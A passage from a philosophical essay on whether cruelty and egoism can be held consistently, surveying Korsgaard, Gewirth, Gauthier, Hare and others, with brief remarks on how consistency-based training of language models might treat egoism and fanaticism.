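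In her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that good actions are the ones that unify the agent who performs them. Timothy Chappell (not the Chappell who wrote about Tuesdays) objects in *Book Review. Self-Constitution* (2010) that an action can unify an agent without being moral. If Gauguin deserts his family to paint in Tahiti, he may become more unified while behaving badly. In Korsgaard's defense, Chappell says that very wicked people are seldom effective in real life. Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept through the afternoon, while Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. Chappell thinks millions died under them because honest and efficient people carried out their orders. But even if he is right about real dictators, the imaginary Caligula is supposed to be effective.

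### Enoch's shmagents

If Korsgaard could show that valuing everyone's humanity is part of what it is to act, she would have a version of constitutivism, the view that we can learn what we have reason to do from what being an agent involves. Chess illustrates the view's appeal. If a player asks why she should avoid checkmate, we can tell her that someone who doesn't try to avoid it isn't really playing.

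David Enoch objected in 2006 that Caligula could not care whether he counts as an agent. He could be a "shmagent", a creature who lacks whatever philosophers decide is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Enoch compares him to someone who likes the look of chess pieces and enjoys moving them around. If you tell this person that he has broken the rules and so isn't playing chess, he can reasonably ask why that should bother him. If a constitutivist answers that there is an independent reason to be an agent, then at least one reason doesn't come from the nature of agency, and constitutivism can't explain all reasons.

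Defenders of constitutivism reply that nobody can quit agency the way one can quit a game. Luca Ferrero argues that a shmagent cannot challenge agency from outside it. Velleman thinks that all agents aim to make sense of themselves. He says that anyone who asks why he should have this aim is asking for a reason, and so already has the aim.

Enoch answers both in "Shmagency Revisited", a chapter of Brady's *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). He argues that being unable to stop caring about something doesn't show that you should care about it. Enoch describes himself as a reluctant patriot who thinks nationalism is unjustified but is moved by his country's flag and the fortunes of its tennis team. He has tried to stop and can't. If he asks why he should care about the tennis, pointing out that he does care doesn't answer him. Enoch adds that showing a sceptic's position to be unstable doesn't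 help either, since a philosopher who published a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers would look silly but might still have a good argument.

Enoch also notices that building more into the definition of agency supports more conclusions about how agents must act, but makes it harder to believe that every agent fits the definition. Velleman requires rather little, namely a desire to make sense of oneself. Caligula plausibly has that desire and satisfies it, since everything he does is intelligible in the light of what he loves. If Korsgaard requires respect for humanity, Caligula is not an agent. But he still commissions roads and hires torturers, and classifying him as a shmagent does not help the senators he arrests.

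### Gewirth's argument from what every agent needs

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) doesn't require Caligula to think well of himself, only to want something. Beyleveld defines an agent as a being that pursues purposes and regards them as reasons for what it does. Whatever the purposes are, an agent who lacks certain things will have trouble achieving them. Gewirth's examples include life, health, food, freedom of action, accurate information and enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour. He sums these up as freedom and well-being. Simplified a little from Beyleveld's reconstruction, an agent must then reason as follows:

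1. I am pursuing a purpose, so I value it enough to act for it.
2. If something is necessary for my purpose, I ought to secure it or give the purpose up.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose I might have, so I ought to defend my having them.
4. Other people could take them from me, so other people ought not to do this against my will. That is, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent.
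6. Every other agent therefore has it as well.

Gewirth claims that an agent who rejected the conclusion would be implicitly denying that he is an agent.

Gewirth has a good answer if Caligula says at step 5 that he has the right only because he is emperor. That would mean he would have had no such right as a slave. But his rank played no part in the first four steps, so as a slave he would have claimed the same right by the same reasoning. If he claims the right at all, then, he has to grant it to other agents. Even Williams, who thought the argument failed, accepted the move from "my being an agent is enough" to "yours is enough too".

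Williams found the mistake earlier, where the agent first claims a right. Step 3 concerns what Caligula should do, such as employing guards and having someone taste his food, while Step 4 concerns what everyone else should do. Williams objected that my need for freedom gives me a reason to oppose interference, but doesn't necessarily give anyone else a reason to do anything. Suppose two shipwrecked sailors are swimming towards a plank that will hold only one of them. Each ought, for his own purposes, to get there first, but neither has to think that the other ought to let him have it.

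Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let O(a, b) mean "a ought to respect and defend b's freedom", and let C be Caligula and V his victim. Step 3 gives

O(C, C)

and applying the same principle to the victim gives

O(V, V)

so the victim ought to defend himself. The moral conclusion that Gewirth wants is O(C, V). He can get it at once by exchanging the letters in O(V, C), the claim that the victim ought to respect Caligula's freedom. But he can't get O(V, C) from O(C, C) by any exchange of letters, because a rule about how each person should treat himself doesn't mention how he should treat others. Korsgaard's argument has the same gap, between the senator's mattering to himself and his mattering to Caligula.

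Williams added that a person may decline to talk about rights at all. Caligula will never permit anyone to lock him up, but it doesn't follow that he thinks he has a right to stay free, because he may just intend to win. Williams also pointed out that people need freedom only for the sake of the things they want. If their needs entitled them to make claims on others, their wants should too, and Caligula, who wants to hear his victims scream, would have a right to hear them.

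Beyleveld accepts this criticism of the argument Williams wrote down, but denies that it was Gewirth's argument. As he reads Gewirth, my needs in general aren't reasons for other people. But there are a few commitments that no agent can reject without failing to understand what it is to be an agent, and Beyleveld thinks every agent must honour these on everyone's behalf. He grants that the argument is valid only if agents have to accept this principle.

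That locates the dispute correctly but probably doesn't settle it. Caligula can agree that the senator is unavoidably committed to defending his own freedom and still ask why he should share that commitment. It is hard to answer him without assuming that agents have to take account of one another. Korsgaard also objects that even if Gewirth's argument succeeded, Caligula would owe it only to himself to spare the senator, and would owe the senator nothing. Beyleveld replies that this misreads Gewirth, because Caligula would owe the duty to the senator on the grounds that the senator is an agent.

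### Gularte's argument from understanding suffering

Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that nobody could fully understand another person's suffering and also value it for its own sake. In the usual story, Caligula knows exactly what his victims are going through and enjoys it. Gularte questions that knowledge without disputing Caligula's consistency.

His first premise is that nobody can value their own suffering for its own sake. By suffering he means an experience that is emotionally unpleasant overall, so a runner who enjoys aching legs is in pain but may not be suffering. He assumes that people who value something would, at least in some circumstances, feel positively towards it. To value suffering for its own sake, a person would have to be able to feel positively about it while experiencing it and paying attention to how it feels. But this positive feeling would become part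 of the experience and make it less unpleasant.

Suppose a woman's experience has a pleasantness of −8, and coming to like it adds 3 (the numbers are invented). Her experience is now at −5, so she no longer has the one she set out to value. Even calm indifference would make it less unpleasant. But disliking it need not change the total, because Gularte thinks that wanting the experience to stop was already part of what made it unpleasant.

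Gularte considers a case in which someone seems to value her own suffering without reducing it. A woman is smarting from an insult about her hair while enjoying a lollipop. When the lollipop runs out, she begins to take as much pleasure in her suffering as she took in the lollipop, so her total pleasure stays the same. Gularte replies that the woman values a new experience, one that includes her liking it, and not the one she had with the lollipop.

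The second premise is that to understand someone else's suffering fully, one must represent it with a similar experience of one's own. Gularte draws on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a colour scientist who has spent her life in grey surroundings and seems to learn something when she finally sees a blue sky. If she went back inside and forgot how the sky looked, she would be worse informed about blue until she remembered it vividly. Gularte infers that we fully understand an experience only while we are having it, remembering it vividly or simulating it.

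Understanding that *another person* is having the experience takes more. Gularte imagines Job biting into a mealy apple while two friends think about him. Eliphaz recalls the texture and thinks, in words, that Job is experiencing something like it. Bildad imagines Job's own experience of the bite, as readers of a gripping biography imagine what happened to its subject. Gularte thinks Bildad understands more. R. M. Hare made a related argument earlier about imagining other people's preferences.

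If both premises are true, Caligula can't fully grasp the senator's agony while delighting in it. To understand the agony at −8, he has to reproduce −8 in his own mind, but his delight would mix with the agony, and he would then be representing something milder.

Gularte's conclusion that suffering is objectively bad also requires the principle that a state of affairs is bad if everyone who fully understood it would necessarily be disposed to disvalue it. He offers little argument for this principle, partly because he thinks many of his opponents already accept it. They deny that anything is objectively bad because they think a sadist could understand everything and remain a sadist.

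Gularte says that the premise most in need of support is that full understanding requires an active experience at that moment, and he treats his conclusion as conditional on it. He acknowledges that nobody could know they had matched another person's suffering exactly, and that someone might understand the suffering without forming any attitude towards it. He also leaves open what we are obliged to do about suffering and whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

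It is hard to believe that Caligula's delight must make the agony he is thinking about seem milder to him. On a pleasant evening, a man can remember a miserable winter without remembering it as less miserable. Gularte replies that all the feelings in a unified mind contribute to one overall balance, so at most a sealed-off part of Caligula could hold the full agony. But then a nurse who is glad that the morphine is working, or who is just enjoying a sweet, also fails to fully understand her patient's pain. Gularte could accept this, but it would mean that most kind people share Caligula's failing.

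Caligula could also alternate, simulating the agony and then gloating over it five minutes later. Gularte would say that by then Caligula no longer fully understands it. Gularte compares people who value what they don't understand to someone who talks at length about a film he has never seen, but Caligula is more like someone who has just watched it.

Gularte suggests that parallel reasoning applies to happiness. If so, anyone who fully understood Caligula's joy in torturing people would have to value that joy for its own sake. This result is also awkward, because many people will think that the joy makes matters worse.

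Gularte's claim has some plausibility as psychology. In *The Enigma of the Will*, Roche (2009) finds the Marquis de Sade's fictional libertines less refined than they claim to be. They look like counterexamples because they boast of their delicate imaginations and profound sensitivity. But one tells his pupil that her happiness will come from comparing her fate with her victim's, which requires her to keep some distance from what the victim suffers. Under Sade's doctrine of apathy, a person must repeat a crime until pleasure replaces the discomfort. Though these are only characters in novels, they suggest that cruelty comes more easily to people who have dulled their feelings.

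Even so, Caligula could concede the whole argument and carry on. If full understanding would spoil his pleasure, he has a good reason, by his own standards, to remain partly ignorant.

### What each argument adds to coherence

Each of these arguments needs a premise besides coherence. Korsgaard's is that people share reasons, so a plea I understand is already a candidate for being my reason. Her point about language doesn't obviously depend on feeling, and it might apply to a language model, which can respond to a request according to its meaning. But when the victim asks how the tormentor would like the same treatment, the question relies on the tormentor minding how he is treated. A system that feels nothing may have no resentment to generalise from. It might still agree that every person matters because it learned from human writing that says so, but then it had the moral premise before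 anyone tested it for consistency.

Gewirth's definition of an agent doesn't mention feeling, so a machine that pursues purposes and treats them as reasons would qualify. The early steps of his argument apply to it rather well, since it too needs information and freedom of action whatever its purposes are. But those steps would only give the machine grounds for resisting interference. To show that it must respect anyone else's freedom, Gewirth has to add that one agent's needs place obligations on another, and Williams's objection to that step is just as strong when the agent is a machine.

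Gularte adds a premise about experience that a system without feelings could never satisfy. Such a system couldn't simulate the senator's agony, so it would never fully understand it, and Gularte's conclusion wouldn't constrain it. It might not *value* anything in his sense, which involves feeling, but it could still consistently rank outcomes with more suffering above outcomes with less and act on that ranking. Training it to give consistent answers would not give it the experience it lacked.

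## Whether egoism can be held consistently

The consistent egoist would torture a senator if, and only if, he stood to gain from it, which makes him a more familiar figure than Caligula. Philosophers have argued in several ways that he contradicts himself.

### Three views called egoism

Psychological egoism, the claim that people ultimately aim only at their own welfare, is probably false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes experiments by Daniel Batson on people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. When Batson gave them an easy way to escape their own distress without helping, they helped no less. The claim can be set aside here, though, because it describes what people do and doesn't settle what they have reason to do. As Moran (2025) points out in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, someone who thinks that only self-interest gives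 people reasons can dismiss a real act of self-sacrifice as ordinary human irrationality.

The other two views are about how to act. A personal egoist says "I pursue my own good" and has no theory about anyone else. A universal egoist says that everyone, including his rivals, ought to pursue their own good. Brian Medlin, an Australian philosopher who attacked egoism in 1957, drew a similar distinction. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (2013) explains it. Medlin thought that only the universal egoist had an ethical theory, and that the personal egoist was indifferent to morals. He also didn't count people as egoists if they recommend selfishness because they expect it to make everyone better off, since he considered them utilitarians.

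Personal egoism is easy to hold consistently. The personal egoist can't contradict himself about what other people ought to do if he has no opinion on it. But if he defends his conduct by saying that his interests are *his*, other people can say the same about theirs, and he has started to become a universal egoist.

The universal egoist's "ought" needn't be a moral one. He can say that people have most reason to pursue their own interests, and leave open whether that counts as a morality.

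### Sidgwick, Moore and Broad on "good for him"

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that egoists could be argued out of their position only if they claimed that their own happiness was good from the point of view of the universe. According to his *Methods of Ethics*, an egoist makes this claim when he says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness. From that point of view, an equal amount of anyone else's happiness is just as good, so his own principle should lead him to aim at everyone's.

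But the egoist can limit himself to claiming that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him*. Sidgwick then saw "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would convert him. A utilitarian could still show him that it usually pays to keep moral rules, but this would only make him a more prudent egoist. In his final chapter, Sidgwick added that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he didn't see how anyone could prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

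G. E. Moore replied that the words "for him" add nothing but confusion. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued roughly as follows:

1. If I obtain something good, the thing can be mine, but its goodness can't be.
2. So when I call something "my own good", I can only mean that it is good absolutely that I should have it.
3. If so, everyone else has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do.
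4. Egoism makes my happiness the only thing I ought to aim at, so my happiness must be the only good thing there is.
5. Egoism treats everyone else's happiness in the same way, so many different things are each the only good thing.

Step 5 is certainly a contradiction, but Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), denied that egoists have to accept it. An egoist can admit that another man's pleasant experiences are exactly as good as his own. He denies only that he has a duty to produce good experiences regardless of who will have them, and he accepts that the other man has no such duty either. Each person then has his own ultimate end, and there is no single state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim. This view is self-consistent, though it contradicts Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being must aim at good generally. Broad thought that Moore had assumed something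 equivalent to the axiom and then attributed the resulting contradiction to egoism itself.

Broad seems right, and one needn't sympathise with egoists to agree. Most people think that a mother ought to put her own child first and that her neighbour ought to put his first. Step 3 implies that the neighbour has as much reason to promote her child's happiness as she has. Moore could reply that more good results when parents look after their own children, but Broad points out that common sense bases the duty directly on the relation between parent and child. Parents who think this way may be mistaken, but they are hardly contradicting themselves.

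Moore's argument is more persuasive when applied to pain. My reason to stop my headache seems to be how it feels, and if that is the whole reason, I have the same reason to stop yours. An egoist can consistently answer that his headache gives him a reason because it feels bad *and* is his, though many people will find this hard to believe.

### Medlin's charge and Kalin's chess player

Medlin believed that ultimate moral principles express what the speaker wants and are meant to make other people want it too, rather than to state facts. On this view, an egoist who tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after himself alone wants to come out on top himself and doesn't care about Tom, Dick or Harry. But he also wants Tom to come out on top and doesn't care about himself, Dick or Harry, and so on for the others. Medlin called this inconsistent rather than contradictory, because the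 clash is between attitudes. Anyone who adopted them all wouldn't know what to do.

John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist could hope that everyone *tries* to win, as a neutral spectator might enjoy a hard-fought game. This hope is consistent but odd for an egoist, since others may succeed at his expense.

Jesse Kalin gave a better answer in "In Defense of Egoism" (1970). A chess player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and check her king, without wanting him to do it or intending to tell him. Her "ought" is a judgment about what he has reason to do, given his position and his aim of winning. Kalin similarly took egoism to mean that people are rationally justified in serving their own interests, without implying that it is good or desirable that they do.

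Kalin has to reject the idea that an "ought" expresses a wish, but he doesn't have to accept moral realism. If "ought" judgments are plans, as Gibbard thinks, the chess player can plan to move the bishop if she is ever in her opponent's position, while hoping that he overlooks the move.

Medlin also wondered why an egoist would preach egoism, since his converts would compete with him. Presumably a sensible egoist would keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that this secrecy may disqualify egoism as a moral theory, but doesn't describe it as an inconsistency.

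### Two egoists and a party

*The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) gives an example of how egoists' aims can conflict even when their judgments don't. Jane wants to go to Ann's party, but only if Brian won't be there. Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there. The table gives Gauthier's payoffs, multiplied by 20 to avoid fractions.

| | Brian goes | Brian stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Jane goes** | Jane 0, Brian 20 | Jane 20, Brian 0 |
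| **Jane stays home** | Jane 10, Brian 2 | Jane 5, Brian 10 |

A universal egoist would make four judgments about them:

- If Brian goes, Jane ought to stay home, because she prefers 10 to 0.
- If Brian stays home, Jane ought to go, because she prefers 20 to 5.
- If Jane goes, Brian ought to go, because he prefers 20 to 0.
- If Jane stays home, Brian ought to stay home, because he prefers 10 to 2.

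Two of these judgments would contradict each other only if they implied that the same person both ought and ought not to do the same thing in the same circumstances, and no two of them do. If Jane and Brian both go, the judgments that Jane ought to have stayed home and that Brian was right to go can be true together.

The aims do conflict, since Brian's favourite outcome is Jane's worst. This conflict becomes a contradiction only if we add that whatever a person ought to aim at ought to happen. Then it ought to happen that Jane is at the party without Brian, and also that she is there with him. But the universal egoist says only what each person has reason to do, not which outcome ought to happen.

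Gauthier raises a subtler problem. Whatever Jane and Brian do, one of them will have made the wrong choice, given what the other did. So if each correctly predicted the other's action, they couldn't both follow the egoist's advice. They can escape this by leaving their actions to chance. If Jane goes with probability 2/7, Brian can expect

going: (2/7 × 20) + (5/7 × 2) = 50/7

staying home: (2/7 × 0) + (5/7 × 10) = 50/7

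and so he can't do better by changing his plans. If Brian goes with probability 3/5, Jane can expect 8 whether she goes or not. Each is then doing as well as possible given the other's policy. The mathematician John Nash proved that at least one such combination exists in every game with finitely many players and options. Gauthier therefore returns the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on the charge that egoism is inconsistent.

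Gauthier thinks the charge of inconsistency is stronger with three players. A, B and C must each show heads or tails without communicating. If all three show heads, each wins $1, and nobody could gain by changing alone. But if A and B both switched to tails, they would win $1.50 each and C would get nothing. If C foresees this, she will show tails too, and then A and B do better by both returning to heads. Gauthier assumes that egoists should coordinate when it would benefit them. On that assumption, egoism requires everyone to show heads, but requires A and B to show tails if C shows heads. He concludes that no egoistic principle can give consistent guidance in every game.

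An egoist could drop the assumption. A can't turn over B's coin, and if she switches alone she loses $1.50, so she has no reason to switch unless she expects B to do it too. The problem can also arise for unselfish people, because Gauthier's "egoist" is anyone who maximises values of his own. Three charities raising money for different causes could face it.

Gauthier also argues that egoism is self-defeating. In another of his games, two players win $2 each if both show heads and $1 each if both show tails. If they differ, the one who shows tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Tails pays better whatever the other player does, so two egoists leave with $1 each when they could have had $2. Gauthier says this isn't a further inconsistency, because the advice is clear and both players can follow it. He thinks it gives egoists a reason to become moral. But if other people can't tell the difference,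 egoists may only have a reason to *seem* moral.

### Nagel on being one person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel (1970) tried to show that an egoist doesn't fully accept that she is one person among many. He modelled his argument on prudence. A woman who will have toothache next week has a reason to see the dentist now, because the present is only one time among others and next week's pain will be just as real. Nagel thought she must likewise recognise that other people are as real as she is.

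Nagel asked what happens when someone describes her situation without the word "I". Suppose she judges that she has a reason to stop her toothache, and the judgment inclines her to act. She can restate it impersonally by saying that a certain person has a toothache and has a reason to stop it. If she sees herself as just one person among others, the restatement should move her as the original did, since it is about the same toothache. But if she is an egoist, it does not move her until she learns that she is that person. Nagel concluded that anyone who rejects impersonal reasons of this kind is committed to a form of solipsism, the view that only oneself is real.

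That seems too strong. A con man knows that his victims have minds, because he makes his living by deceiving them. An egoist can also point out that the impersonal description records *whose* toothache it is, and that she thinks reasons depend on that fact. In *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Thomas tries to revive Nagel's argument, but reports that Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it so decisively in 1974 that Nagel abandoned it.

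Still, an egoist who rejects Nagel's view must accept that her own agony doesn't in itself give anyone else a reason to help her. If a stranger steps over her as she lies injured in the street, she may hate what is happening but, like Caligula on the rack, she can't resent it. She can offer the stranger money or threaten him, but she can't sincerely tell him that he ought to help because she is in pain.

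Few selfish people are consistent egoists. Most resent being cheated and believe that the person who cheated them had a reason not to. A demand for consistency would put pressure on these people, but they could satisfy it by giving up either their selfishness or their resentment.

### Parfit's attack from both sides

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit challenged egoism, which he called the self-interest theory, without needing to show that it contradicts itself. He argued that egoism is neutral between times but partial between persons. It tells a man to give up a small pleasure today for a larger one in thirty years, because it doesn't matter when he gets it, but to ignore a larger benefit to a stranger, because it does matter who gets it. Sidgwick had already asked why an egoist should care more about his own future feelings than about other people's.

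The egoist holds that it matters who receives a benefit but not when it comes, and this position can be attacked from two sides. A moralist can ask why the person should matter if the time doesn't. The present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do what best fulfils the desires they have now, leads to the opposite attack. Imagine a young man who doesn't care whether he will have a pension. The egoist tells him to save for one, since he will want it later. The young man replies that if he may ignore other people's desires because they aren't his, he may ignore his future desires because he doesn't have them yet.

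If the egoist argues that a young man should save for later because only the amount of good matters, not its timing, then it shouldn't matter who gets the good either, and the moralist is right. If he says instead that people may favour what is close to them, the young man can use the same reasoning to justify not saving.

The egoist can still take it as basic that the difference between persons matters and the difference between times doesn't. That is consistent, but he can no longer present egoism as the view that assumes the least, because the present-aim theory assumes less.

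Parfit also questioned whether personal identity matters enough to support egoism. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both of the resulting people have his memories and goals. He would reasonably care about both, but he can't be identical to both, since they are two different people. Parfit inferred that the man's special concern depends on psychological connections, such as memory, which may be weak between a man of twenty and the same man at eighty. An egoist could reply that an unbroken chain of such connections is enough to justify caring about his old age. Even if he accepted Parfit's view, he would only have to change the scope of his concern, which would still exclude most strangers.

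### What would exclude the egoist

An egoist can hold either personal or universal egoism consistently, as long as he doesn't say that his happiness is good from an impartial point of view. A man who thinks everyone ought to serve *him* is in a weaker position, unless he can point to something about himself that justifies the special treatment.

Gauthier explains the difference with two principles about reasons. He considers whether to put a nuclear waste site in the Antarctic or in Allegheny County, near his home in Pittsburgh. He has a reason to choose the Antarctic because that choice improves his chances of survival. On the weaker principle, anyone else whose chances it improves has a similar reason. On the stronger one, which he attributes to Moore, R. M. Hare and Nagel, everyone able to make the choice has a reason to improve *Gauthier's* chances, even someone living in the Antarctic.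 A universal egoist satisfies the weaker principle, which is all that consistency seems to require.

To exclude the egoist, we need the stronger principle or something like it, such as Sidgwick's axiom of impartiality or Korsgaard's claim that people share reasons. A more modest claim would also do, such as that a child's drowning is by itself a reason to save her. A. C. Ewing objected that an egoist has to deny this. Most people will think that this is enough to refute egoism, but the egoist can make this mistake about the importance of the child's life without contradicting himself.

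A developer could add the missing premise, that people's reasons can't conflict, to consistency training without noticing. If the developer wrote ICM's contradiction check to treat "Jane ought to keep Brian away from the party" and "Brian ought to go" as inconsistent, training would penalise egoism, but only because of that premise. If the check tested only whether the advice stayed the same when Jane and Brian exchanged names and circumstances, a universal egoist would pass, and so would a model fine-tuned to give everyone equally selfish advice.

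## Coherent fanatics and the pull of single principles

A universal egoist can give Jane and Brian equally selfish advice because he doesn't have to want either of them to follow it. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare's account of moral judgment rules this out. He held that moral judgments are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely says that Brian ought to go to the party wants Brian to go. He also held that they are universalizable, meaning that a judgment about one case commits the speaker to the same judgment about every case that differs only in who occupies which position. A moral judgment therefore passes Hare's test only if the speaker can accept it in every position, including the victim's.

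The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains the test with an example from his *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says only "I will put A in prison", we may have no argument against him. But if he says that he *ought* to, he implies that C ought to imprison him too, which he presumably doesn't want. Even if B had no debts, he would still have to accept that he should be imprisoned if he were in A's situation.

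Caligula fails this test, since he would hate to be on the rack. But failing doesn't matter to him, because the test works only on people who want to be in the right, and he never needed to say that he ought to torture anyone.

### The Nazi who would accept his own death

Some people with monstrous views want to be right and still pass a test of consistency. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare imagined showing a Nazi apparently conclusive evidence that he himself was Jewish by birth. Hare thought most Nazis would then abandon the principle that Jews should die. But one might answer that he and his family must go to the camps like the rest. He would accept the principle even as its victim, so Hare's test can't show that he is inconsistent.

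In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) distinguishes ideals from interests. Roughly, a person's interests concern what happens to him, while an ideal is a view of how people or societies should be. Imagining himself as the victim works on someone who ignores other people's interests, because it makes those interests his own. It doesn't work on a fanatic, because he already ranks his own interests below his ideal.

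Hare wasn't satisfied with this result, and in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he added a premise. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, defends the new argument, which goes roughly as follows when applied to the Nazi:

1. The Nazi judges that he ought to kill his Jewish neighbour.
2. He must therefore want someone to kill *him* in the imagined case where he is in his neighbour's exact position, with his neighbour's wishes.
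3. He knows that the neighbour desperately wants to live, so he knows that in that position he would desperately want to live.
4. Nobody can fully know this without wanting, now, to be spared in the imagined case.
5. The Nazi then has two conflicting wishes about the same case. Unless the murderous one is stronger, he has to give up his judgment.

The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* says that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic". This refers to step 4, which is certainly the step most open to doubt. A sober man knows that he would want heroin if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't now want anyone to give it to him in that case. Similarly, Parfit's young man knows that he will want a pension and still doesn't care whether he gets one.

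Elstein answers the heroin example by saying that we needn't adopt the wishes we would have in another position if they would be irrational or against our interests there. This deals with the addict but doesn't obviously help with the Nazi. The neighbour's wish to live is rational and in his interests, so Elstein's restricted step still requires the Nazi to share it. But the Nazi can reply that he gives his own interests no weight against the purity of the race, and doesn't see why he should give them any in an imagined case.

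Hare thought that the meaning of the word "I" settled this, because to suppose "if I were Napoleon" is already to side to some extent with what Napoleon wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how logic could dictate anyone's attitude to a possible situation in this way. Elstein himself gives the example of someone who knows that he would want Venice to survive if he cared about it, but who has no wish that it survive in that case. Gularte's argument about fully understanding suffering faces a similar doubt, but Hare's claim is broader because it covers preferences of every kind.

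### Adding up the preferences

Suppose that step 4 is sound after all. The fanatic then prevails only if his preference is stronger than those opposing it, so the result depends on how he compares them. Suppose he wants two people dead with strength 9, and each of them wants to live with strength 6. As Hare described the procedure, the fanatic imagines himself in one position at a time. He compares 9 with 6 each time and wins, although the two opposing preferences add up to 12. Ingmar Persson pointed out this flaw in 1989. Elstein repairs it by requiring the fanatic to bring every preference back to the actual situation and weigh them all together there.

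Elstein also assumes that each person's preferences, taken as a whole, are as strong as anyone else's. A victim's wish to stay alive will be among his strongest. The fanatic's wish to kill him would therefore have to be nearly the strongest preference the fanatic has, and even then it couldn't justify killing more than one person.

Many mild fanatics are more dangerous than a single fierce one. If a thousand people each want ten others dead with strength 1, and each of the ten wants to live with strength 60, the preferences for killing outweigh those against it by 1,000 to 600. Gibbard proposed excluding from step 4 any preferences that don't concern a person's own life, and Elstein adopts the idea. A fanatic then acquires his victims' wishes to live but not his allies' wishes to kill, so he must weigh his own preference, with strength 1, against a total of 600.

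But the fanatic still has his own preference, which his critics don't have to share. Hare conceded in 1988 that if this preference is strong enough, "we cannot argue with him". Elstein replies that the fanatic should ask how his preference can count morally when everyone else is justified in ignoring it. That may trouble a fanatic who agrees that others are justified in ignoring it, but most fanatics think other people fail to see something important.

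Hare's answer defeats most fanatics if we accept his disputed claim about knowledge. It also commits everyone who accepts it to preference utilitarianism, which says we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, giving each the same weight. Even a sadist's wishes might then count. Elstein argues that if we were sadists, we would usually want treatment rather than victims, but he admits that this gives no good reason to exclude the wishes of an incurable sadist.

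### Huck Finn's bad conscience

Jonathan Bennett looked to sympathy, rather than better reasoning, for protection against bad principles. In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), he discusses the episode in Mark Twain's novel where Huck is helping Jim, a slave, escape down the Mississippi. Huck believes in slavery, as his whole town does. His conscience tells him that he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to give Jim up, and he lies. Huck has no argument for what he did, only his feeling for Jim, and he thinks he did wrong out of weakness.

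Bennett contrasts Huck, whose sympathy for Jim won out over his principles and kept Jim free, with Heinrich Himmler. In 1943 Himmler told SS generals that they had seen heaps of corpses and, apart from some cases of human weakness, had remained decent. Bennett takes Himmler to have felt some sympathy for the people he was killing, but to have seen it as a temptation and overcome it for the sake of his principles, apparently suffering stomach trouble as a result.

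A third figure, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, had no such conflict between his feelings and his principles. He thought that God justly condemns many people to eternal torment and that the saved will enjoy the sight. Bennett found no sign that sympathy for the damned troubled Edwards, and judged his morality worse than Himmler's.

Bennett advises people to let their sympathies put pressure on their principles, and sometimes to change the principles. But he doesn't recommend following every feeling. If a sick child screams at the sight of the doctor, his mother should still hand him over, however much she pities him.

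Huck could have become consistent by rejecting slavery or by hardening his heart, and hardening his heart would have meant changing fewer of his judgments. Suppose he had written down twenty moral judgments, of which nineteen followed from what his town had taught him about property and the twentieth was that he shouldn't betray Jim. Anyone who knew the nineteen would predict the opposite of the twentieth. A method like ICM, which favors labels that can be predicted from one another, would tend to change the twentieth. A present-day model would probably do better than Huck, because its training data includes a great deal of writing against slavery, from which it could predict the judgment about Jim. The risk would be greatest where nearly all of its training data shared the same mistake.

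### Why an anti-realist would look for principles

Huck gives up on right and wrong and decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in a pair of essays what is wrong with this policy if moral anti-realism is true. Realists have a reason to resolve conflicts between their intuitions, because they treat those intuitions as evidence about moral facts, and facts can't conflict. But if there are no independent moral facts, a person could apparently follow her gut in each case. Carlsmith notes that a slaveholder could have said the same, but thinks anti-realists still need to explain what the slaveholder gets wrong.

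Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, so being willing to be inconsistent gives a person no extra options in that case. But people can have intransitive preferences. Carlsmith illustrates this with a well-known argument in population ethics. It starts with five people who have wonderful lives, each at a welfare of 100 (the numbers are invented). It seems better to raise them to 101 and also create 1,000 lizards whose lives are just worth living, at 1. It seems better still to have 1,005 creatures all at 2, because total welfare, average welfare and equality are all higher. If "better than" is transitive, 1,005 barely contented lizards are better than the five wonderful lives, which most people find absurd.

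An anti-realist might reject the lizards by letting her preferences be circular. Carlsmith considers two arguments against this and finds both inadequate. The first is that she may like having orderly values. But order is then only one of many things she cares about, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh her horror at the lizards. The second is that people with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that brings them back to where they started. She can answer that she will make a plan and stick to it, and that the expected losses are small.

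Becoming coherent also requires someone to give up a preference she really holds. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she has to abandon one of the three. Carlsmith points out that she could become many different coherent agents, and the prospect of saving a dollar doesn't help her choose among them.

Carlsmith answers that looking for principles lets people see what they are doing with their lives. Suppose a man eating pork chops is horrified to hear about someone who keeps a dog in a crate too small for it to turn over. He then remembers that farmers keep pigs in much the same way, and feels nothing. He could shrug this off, but if he tries to explain the difference, he might guess that he cares about soft fur, and then discover that he would be just as upset about a hippopotamus in a crate.

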